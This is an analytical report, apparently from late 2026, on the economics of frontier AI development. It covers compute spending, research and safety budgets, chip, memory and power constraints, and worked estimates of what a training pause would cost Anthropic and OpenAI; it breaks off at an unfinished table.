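Cloud companies report that demand for their chips still exceeds supply, whereas most of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom sat unused. In this respect, investors in the AI expansion are better placed than telecoms investors were.

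But chips lose their value much faster than fibre. The Business Times estimates that a chip may stay profitable for only two to five years before newer ones make it uncompetitive. About 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Investors who buy a failed AI company's chips can't wait a decade for demand to catch up, although its buildings and power connections would last longer.

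A cloud company's chips can keep running after it goes bankrupt. Suppose a company owes lenders $30 million a year for a group of chips that cost $10 million a year to run. If it rents them out for $45 million a year, it makes $5 million. If rents fall to $25 million, it has only $15 million left after running costs, so it can't pay its lenders and fails. A new owner who bought the chips cheaply would keep renting them out, because they would still earn that $15 million a year.

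After a crash, AI developers would therefore still have most of today's compute, and those with plenty of cash might rent it for less, but developers would struggle to get much more. Since each further gain from scale requires multiplying the compute, a loss of funding would hold back future models much more than the use of existing ones. The longer the funding shortage lasted, the further the ageing chips would fall behind what developers needed.

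## What does the money buy in research?

Frontier AI developers spend most of their research money on compute, and they use most of that compute for experiments rather than for training the models they release. A fast-growing share of the money pays for AI models that do research themselves. Universities have far less compute than these companies, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the new money reaches AI safety research.

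### More people, and even more chips

Frontier developers roughly doubled or tripled their staff every year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic has kept up that pace. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, after growing by about 170 per cent in a year.

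Spending on compute has grown faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it spends about $7.5 million per employee per year.

Salaries are therefore probably becoming a smaller part of research costs. In a 2024 estimate, researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training a model. A developer with that split would spend $1 on researchers for every $2 on compute. If its staff grew 2.5-fold in a year while its compute spending grew fourfold, and pay per person stayed the same, it would spend $2.50 on researchers for every $8 on compute. The researchers' share would fall from 33 to 24 per cent, or by less if pay rose.

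The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, such as salespeople and lawyers. If Anthropic has mostly hired people to serve its new customers, its research staff has grown by less than 170 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers, split by seniority.

### Experiments take most of the research compute

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a released model. Researchers also test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release.

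The best-known estimate of how much research and training compute spending goes to the final training runs of released models is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Documents that OpenAI had shown to investors put its training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on research and training together. It then estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the models. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those ranges imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the released models was about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the $5 billion.

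That range is wide, but even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of $5 billion. The total is uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year.

Two Chinese developers have since published accounts, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at both.

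| Developer | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares measure spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait for results or fix failed jobs.

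If a developer spends most of its research budget finding out what works, a rival can save a lot of money by reading a paper, hearing a rumour or training its own model on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, though much of its high share comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. But if the argument is right, a frontier developer's experiments also help its competitors, so not all of its spending adds to its lead.

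OpenAI has shifted its compute from research toward customers, while Anthropic has done the opposite. Research and training took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spending on research and training still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the 2025 split would give research and training about $25 billion.

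Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 52 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at least 66 per cent a year later. But some of the internal use has little to do with research, since Anthropic's sales and operations teams also use Claude.

### Buying research labour by the hour

A developer that wants more human researchers has to find them, persuade them to join and wait while they learn the job. But it can buy AI research labour directly by spending more on inference to run extra copies of its model, as long as it has the chips.

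Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures published by Anthropic, which show that the value of the company's own Claude use first exceeded its monthly spending on staff in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Anthropic calculates this value at the prices it charges customers, and it excludes shares from staff pay. Both choices make AI labour look larger relative to human labour than a comparison of costs would. If internal use costs as much to run as customer use, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent the equivalent of roughly 15 per cent of its cash payroll on it in April. The customer price better reflects what Anthropic gave up, because the company was short of compute and could have sold some of the capacity it used internally.

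A 250-fold rise in eight months means doubling about every month. To estimate roughly what that could mean for chip demand, suppose Anthropic's payroll in April 2026 was $250 million, so internal use was worth the same. In 2025, the company spent some $240 million a month on staff and everything else apart from compute. Five more monthly doublings would bring the value of internal use to $8 billion a month by September. At 15 cents per dollar of value, that use would cost $1.2 billion a month to run, more than a third of the company's monthly compute bill in the third quarter.

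The true figure could be much lower, because use may have grown fastest early in the year. Still, the calculation suggests that Anthropic's own use of its models may have left fewer chips for its customers, which would be another reason it paid extra for short-term capacity that quarter.

None of this measures how useful the work was. An AI agent that spends ten hours failing at a task adds as much to the total as one that spends ten hours succeeding. Anthropic's figures on code have the same weakness. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet Anthropic's engineers had reported only a fourfold gain in productivity, and even that was probably too high. Engineers may now ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, and they must spend time checking it.

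OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent is easier to interpret because it concerns a result. But it covers only one project and doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI. No outside body has checked either company's figures. METR's study of Anthropic estimated a different quantity, namely how much faster the company's models were improving.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of developers' research spending goes on running AI systems that do research, so they can't tell whether AI labour has made total research effort grow faster than they assume. Total effort could grow slowly even with a 250-fold rise in AI labour, if AI labour started as a tiny share of it.

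One proposal is for developers to report the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would measure AI's contribution to research much better than lines of code, although people would disagree about which advances count and who deserves the credit.

More AI labour also doesn't guarantee more results. If AI researchers propose ten times as many experiments but the developer has only twice as many chips, most of the proposals will have to wait. The AI researchers may still help by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them with less compute. One study compared what developers did as the relative prices of labour and compute changed, to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute, but its findings were inconclusive.

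### What universities and governments can afford

Universities were falling behind industry in AI research well before the current expansion. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also compared the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021 with the more than $340 billion that industry spent worldwide. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because it compares one country's government with companies worldwide and includes much industrial spending that isn't research. Even so, a university department can't afford a $500 million training run.

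Governments have responded with computing programmes of their own. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the large companies access to computing power and data. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent more than twice that on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time and other resources donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

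President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order did not provide new money, which has to come from Congress. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part.

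The European Union's plan involves more chips. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. It designed the sites as partnerships with private investors, and wants European companies and researchers to train very large models in Europe. Even if each chip matched 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, one site would have the computing power of only 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

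In these cases, industry's success seems to have drawn in public money rather than replaced it. Governments want to give their researchers tools that companies already have, or to keep up with other countries. No one can know what they would have spent if private investment had stayed small. Some of the public money may also add to the feedback loop, since the programmes need chips and models that the large companies sell.

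The evidence that industry takes researchers from universities is stronger, but the rising share of PhDs who go into industry doesn't prove that academic AI research has shrunk. Industry and universities could both gain researchers if the number of graduates grew enough. Universities might still lose the people best able to use large amounts of compute, and a public supercomputer would not by itself bring them back.

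### Does safety research get its share?

Safety research needs money for the same things as other AI research, including people, chips and access to advanced models. The best available estimates of its share of AI research are based on numbers of papers, not spending. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although the number of safety papers per year roughly quadrupled over that period.

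A count of papers is a poor guide to spending. A short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment that used thousands of chips, and developers don't publish all of their safety work. The estimate also predates most of the growth in spending. Funding for safety research has probably grown since, but its share of the total could have fallen even if the amount grew several-fold.

The companies' promises don't show how much they spend on research. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute, and the company disbanded the team that month. The pledge did not cover compute OpenAI secured later, so the promised amount would be a very small part of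 what OpenAI uses now.

Safety spending is hard to measure partly because it overlaps with product development. Anthropic uses Claude to automate safety audits, according to Business Standard, and uses the same chips to write code and run experiments. The company tells investors that its safety techniques will let it get "substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing models. If a method for supervising AI agents makes them safer and also lets the company hand them more research, an accountant could book its whole cost as either safety or product development.

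A company selling shares may also prefer not to draw attention to what safety costs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear such costs. If he is right, Anthropic could be spending more on safety than investors would guess. Outsiders could estimate safety spending better if developers reported how many people and how much compute they assign mainly to safety, and listed separately the work that also makes their models more useful.

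## What limits the loop when nobody tries to slow it?

The tightest limit on the loop in late 2026 is the supply of memory and advanced chips, which takes years to expand however much developers offer to pay. Electric power was the main shortage in 2024 and 2025 and could be again. Spending that has to keep multiplying will also eventually be limited by the size of the world economy, which grows by only a few per cent a year.

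### Chips and memory

Large orders push up prices, and DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, is an extreme case. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4 per cent. Buyers therefore paid about 4.5 times as much per unit.

AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but this gets harder as AI's share of the market grows. AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that takes three to four times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

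Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that DRAM production capacity will grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, new computing capacity would grow more than sixfold over the same two years. If AI takes half of all DRAM in 2026, its supply could only triple by 2028, even if every other buyer gave up its share. Either each unit of compute would have to come with about half as much memory, or growth would slow. Faster chips may allow some of that reduction, but CNAS reports that the amount of memory in each AI chip is also rising exponentially.

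SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits if customers believe this, because they will then accept higher prices and longer contracts. But customers are also committing their own money. A Citi analyst told Hindustan Times that new contracts run for up to five years, with 25 to 30 per cent paid in advance. Accounts differ on how much SK Hynix has already sold. Hindustan Times reports that its DRAM and next-generation high-bandwidth memory are sold out through 2029, while Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports long-term agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

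Most of the processors come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC and the memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had just set off the AI boom. Because a new factory takes two to four years to build, CNAS attributes the shortage partly to that lower spending. TSMC has since raised its spending, to as much as $56 billion in 2026 according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

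Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. But in May 2026, CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though Nvidia had replaced it with faster chips.

### Power and construction time

AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, but if new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips still rises by nearly 80 per cent.

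Individual sites are growing too. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported a projection that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June 2030 if trends continued. That is about eight times the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 GW and $35 billion. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and companies earn nothing from chips that are waiting for a grid connection.

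Shortages of power and chips also affect each other. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. When the power arrives, there may be too few chips. CNAS notes that Microsoft called energy its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their tightest constraint had moved from power to chips.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for compute at different scales.

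| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

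Epoch AI expects investors to commit money in steps, checking the returns from each before funding the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for those returns, which slows growth. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth Epoch measured, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute by about 2030. Allowing for the longer waits moves that date to about 2035.

Builders can sometimes go much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers' spending has also grown more than 2.2-fold a year since Epoch AI's projection.

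Some of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's compute, which can't continue for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started at 25 per cent and their compute grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need 49 per cent of the total in 2027 and 96 per cent in 2029. Google, Meta and thousands of other companies want compute too, so the three developers' compute growth would have to slow to roughly the world's rate before then.

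### What each further gain costs

Measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. At 4.5 points per doubling, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 10 points. A gain of 20 points takes about 25 times the original compute, and a gain of 30 takes about 125 times.

Other measures make the returns look worse. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues put it at about 90 times. The gap comes mostly from the exponent α in the scaling law, because halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The 2020 value of 0.05 gives about a million. Fogelson and colleagues use the later Chinchilla results, with an exponent of about 0.15, and count only the part of the loss that training can remove. If compute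 grows fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes less than three years and a millionfold increase takes almost nine.

Neither figure measures what a gain is worth to customers. If customers pay for the length of task a model can finish, the model's value could grow along with the compute. But a participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* points out that if a human worker earns a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, so doubling the length doesn't pay if it takes more than twice the compute. The same person thinks this is probably too simple, since a model that can finish a whole project may be worth more than the hours it saves.

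The cost of keeping up the recent pace is easier to calculate. The table starts from the $500 million per training run that Bengio and colleagues give for early 2026, and assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The last column also assumes that compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI finds it has since the early 2010s.

| Year | Cost of one run, constant chip prices | Cost of one run, cheaper compute |
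|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2028 | $12.5 billion | $7 billion |
| 2030 | $313 billion | $103 billion |
| 2032 | $7.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

If world output stays at roughly $120 trillion a year, 1 per cent of it is $1.2 trillion. A single training run would cost that much in late 2030 if compute prices stay constant, and in late 2031 if compute gets cheaper. One developer's total spending on research and training compute would reach that level sooner, because it also includes experiments. If final runs remained about a tenth of that total, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would pass $1.2 trillion in early 2030, even with cheaper compute.

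Better algorithms can postpone the date much further, but only if developers accept slower progress. Recent models have gained from a fivefold yearly increase in compute and a roughly threefold yearly increase in algorithmic efficiency, which together are equivalent to 15 times as much compute each year. If a developer settled for a fivefold yearly increase in this combined total, with algorithms still supplying threefold, its spending on each run would need to rise only 26 per cent a year. One run would then not cost 1 per cent of today's world output until the late 2050s. On a logarithmic scale, capabilities would improve about 60 per cent as fast as before.

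Revenue would come under strain earlier. Even allowing for cheaper compute, the cost of a run grows 3.8-fold a year, so a developer that spends a constant share of its revenue on runs needs that revenue to grow by about 40 per cent every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If it grew 3.8-fold a year from October's annualised $81 billion, it would reach about $1.2 trillion a year by October 2028, or 1 per cent of world output.

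Sales will almost certainly slow before that, though training need not slow at the same time. A $500 million run is less than 1 per cent of $81 billion in revenue, so the developer could spend a larger share. But if the cost of a run kept growing at this pace for three years, a single run would cost a third of that revenue.

### How delays turn a shortage into a glut

Companies have to order capacity before they know what demand will be when it opens. In a hypothetical market, new capacity takes two years to build, and builders assume that demand will keep growing at the latest year's rate. Demand has been growing by 50 per cent a year. It then doubles in each of the next two years, after which growth slows to 20 per cent.

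| Year | Demand | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Balance |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 50 short |
| 3 | 400 | 225 | 175 short |
| 4 | 480 | 800 | 320 spare |
| 5 | 576 | 1,600 | 1,024 spare |

Almost two-thirds of the capacity is idle by year 5, even though demand never falls. The builders ordered most of that capacity during the shortage, when demand was doubling.

The AI industry looks closer to year 2 or 3 than year 4. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, and calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40 per cent of the world's supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion. These ranges overlap too much to establish when the shortage begins. The gap between the growth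 rates can't last, because rising prices would push customers to use less or switch to smaller models.

Evans, a technology analyst, argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary, because at least $1 trillion of data centre spending is on its way and the shortage in early 2026 came mainly from one use, software development. If that is right, buyers may be mistaking a single surge in demand for a lasting growth rate, which is the mistake the table describes for builders.

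Chipmakers have overbuilt before. During the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough chips, and manufacturers built more than customers needed. Repeated gluts have helped reduce the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

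This caution makes a glut less likely but prolongs the shortage. Prepaid contracts encourage memory makers to build more, since buyers bear part of the loss if demand falls short. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, still lists future overcapacity as a risk.

### When will growth slow?

The most detailed case that growth can continue to about 2030 is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimates that chip factories could by then support a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ calculations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach the estimated limit in about 2030. The estimate is very uncertain, though. If the limit is at the bottom of the range, 10²⁹, they will reach it in late 2028.

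People's decisions could also matter more than physical limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with shortages of chips or energy. Sentiment can change quickly, as the market fall in autumn 2026 showed.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", in large part because reinforcement learning is becoming expensive to scale. It used little compute at first, so developers could multiply it cheaply. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 10, raising the second figure to 100 increases the total from 110 to 200, less than double. Raising it again to 1,000 increases the total from 200 to 1,100, more than fivefold. Ord thought in 2026 that developers had about one cheap tenfold increase left and could afford one more after it. He adds that reinforcement learning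 mainly improves abilities that a computer can check, so models may have improved less at everything else than their test scores suggest.

Other sources of growth are also running out. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will start growing three to four times more slowly sometime between 2027 and 2029, around when developers run out of natural text to train on.

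*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. The threefold figure is the weak point because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so it might slow too.

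The latest data show no clear slowdown. Growth in new computing capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold from 2024, and Epoch AI can't yet tell whether a further decline is real or a lull before Nvidia's next chips. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures are consistent with Ord's expectation of only a little slowing in 2026. Memory production forecasts suggest that compute growth may weaken in 2027 or 2028. Progress in capabilities could last longer if algorithms keep improving.

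### Limits that ignore risk

These limits slow the loop regardless of what developers are building. A memory shortage can delay a harmless image generator as much as a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. It may also hurt outside safety researchers more than frontier developers. CNAS expects well-funded companies to absorb higher prices while academics lose access to compute. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $690 billion of planned investment by the largest technology companies.

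Developers short of compute also have to decide what to cut. CNAS describes companies choosing between stricter limits on customers, higher prices, smaller models and less research. Developers could instead cut safety research, which uses the same chips.

Power shortages influence where companies build. A region with spare electricity attracts data centres whether or not its government can oversee them, and restrictions in one place may move construction elsewhere.

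The timing of the chip shortage is just as arbitrary. New memory factories should open from 2028, and a glut could suddenly make very large training runs affordable, whether or not researchers had learned to control the resulting models. Developers could still use any efficient methods they had found during the shortage, so they would get more out of each new chip. A better algorithm or a new use of an existing model could also produce a dangerous ability while chips were still scarce.

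## What would slowing down cost a developer?

A developer with Anthropic's finances could pause training new models for six months and still pay its suppliers, even if its sales stopped growing. Losing customers to a rival's newer model would probably cost it more than its supplier contracts would. How much it would lose depends on what it slows and whether its rivals slow down too.

### Four ways to slow down

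"Slowing down" can mean delaying a release, pausing the training of more capable models, ordering less new compute, or stopping service, and each of these affects a different part of the loop.

| Act | What it interrupts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Revenue from the new model | Training, and use of the new model inside the company |
| Pausing the training of more capable models | The supply of future models | Sales of existing models |
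| Ordering less new compute | Growth in compute, a year or more later | Everything that runs on chips already on order |
| Stopping service | Revenue, immediately | Training, possibly on more chips than before |

A developer that delays a release loses sales, but its staff can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one, so the research loop may barely slow. Withdrawing a dangerous model from sale protects the public, but it also frees the chips that served customers. A developer with enough cash could use those chips to train its next model sooner.

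Pausing training comes closest to what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for in September 2026. Observer quotes him as writing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic kept signing compute contracts that autumn. It could add compute and still slow capability improvements if it used the new chips to serve customers, but it would then have more chips ready for training when the slowdown ended.

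### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's October prospectus left its total commitments blank. It listed $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. MarketWatch added possible spending under other deals to get a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that as a fixed debt. The amendment of 10 November gives a total of $900.9 billion. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports, and most of the rest runs from 2031 to 2045.

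Anthropic can leave some of these contracts much more easily than others. The table combines details from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
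|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | After a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Equipment leases | After a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

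The Amazon contract is an example of a non-cancellable commitment. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion. But if the minimum applies to the whole ten years and not to each year, a brief pause need not cause a shortfall, because Anthropic could catch up later.

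The SpaceX contract costs much more per month but is far easier to leave. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, or 46 per cent of Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of March 2027, it could stop paying around the start of June and avoid most of the $120.5 billion.

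Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76 per cent, firm. The less certain part probably includes the SpaceX deal. Anthropic can't necessarily cancel the rest of that part, though, because a regulator or a lender may decide whether a condition is met. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those arrangements have no fixed amounts.

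### Could Anthropic pay without growing?

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's contracted revenue at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. The prospectus states that the company must increase its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

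That is true over a decade, but Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long period without growth. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae, and expected to keep roughly $85 billion of the proceeds from its November listing, which would bring the total to about $217 billion.

Its contracted payments are $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. The remaining $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Costs other than compute, excluding the one-off charge for charitable donations, ran at an annual rate of about $22 billion in the third quarter.

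If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would use up about $12 billion of its savings in the first year and $58 billion in each year after that, and would have roughly $16 billion left at the end of 2030. If revenue halved immediately and stayed there, the money would run out around the middle of 2029. These estimates assume that Anthropic buys no further compute, borrows nothing and keeps the SpaceX contract. They are rough, but a six-month pause would have to cut sales drastically before Anthropic couldn't pay its bills.

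OpenAI has less room to slow down than Anthropic. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reports in *OpenAI營收踩煞車！AI股反彈踢鐵板* that OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of chips and compute by 2030, and that its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. That is about $15 of commitments for every dollar of run rate, compared with $5.60 for Anthropic over roughly the same period. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter, but it loses far more money than Anthropic does. Friar warned other executives in April that OpenAI might struggle to pay for its data centres if revenue didn't keep up with costs, according to 박's *‘비용의 덫’ 걸린 오픈AI… 성장 둔화에 IPO ‘빨간불’·증시 휘청*.

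How firm OpenAI's commitments are matters as much as their size. A company that has committed $750 billion but has many ways to exit its contracts could find it easier to slow down than one that has committed half as much and has no way to exit. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus with the terms of its commitments.

### How slower growth makes money dearer

Some of Anthropic's financing gets more expensive if its revenue falls short. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its Broadcom lease bills with convertible notes instead of cash. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would rise from $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes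 into shares at 85 per cent of the market price, getting $100 of shares for every $85 of debt and diluting other shareholders' stakes.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, which Mint reports it releases in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A training pause that didn't affect revenue or chip deliveries would therefore put neither source of funding at risk, but ordering less compute could cost Anthropic some of Amazon's money even if sales were excellent.

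Shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to resume training. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which would make the next round of funding more expensive.

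### A six-month training pause, worked through

When a developer pauses training, it can use the freed chips to serve customers. Its revenue may rise at first, but fall later as rivals release newer models.

Suppose a developer earns $7 billion a month, close to Anthropic's October run rate, and would go on earning exactly that without a pause. It stops training more capable models for six months, on these assumptions:

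- The freed chips let it sell 20 per cent more during the pause, at today's prices.
- It would have released a new model after three months, and now releases it after nine.
- During each month of that delay, rivals win a further 5 per cent of its original business.
- All the lost business returns when the new model comes out.
- Its costs don't change.

Revenue rises to $8.4 billion a month for the first three months. It slips to $7.35 billion by month six, then drops to $5.6 billion in month seven, because the developer has moved the chips back to training and still has no new model to sell. By month nine, revenue falls to $4.9 billion. Over the nine months, the developer earns $64 billion, about $1 billion more than it would have without pausing.

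A small change in the assumptions reverses that result. The table shows the gain or loss in billions of dollars over the nine months.

| Business lost per month of delay | All the extra capacity sells | Half of it sells | None of it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
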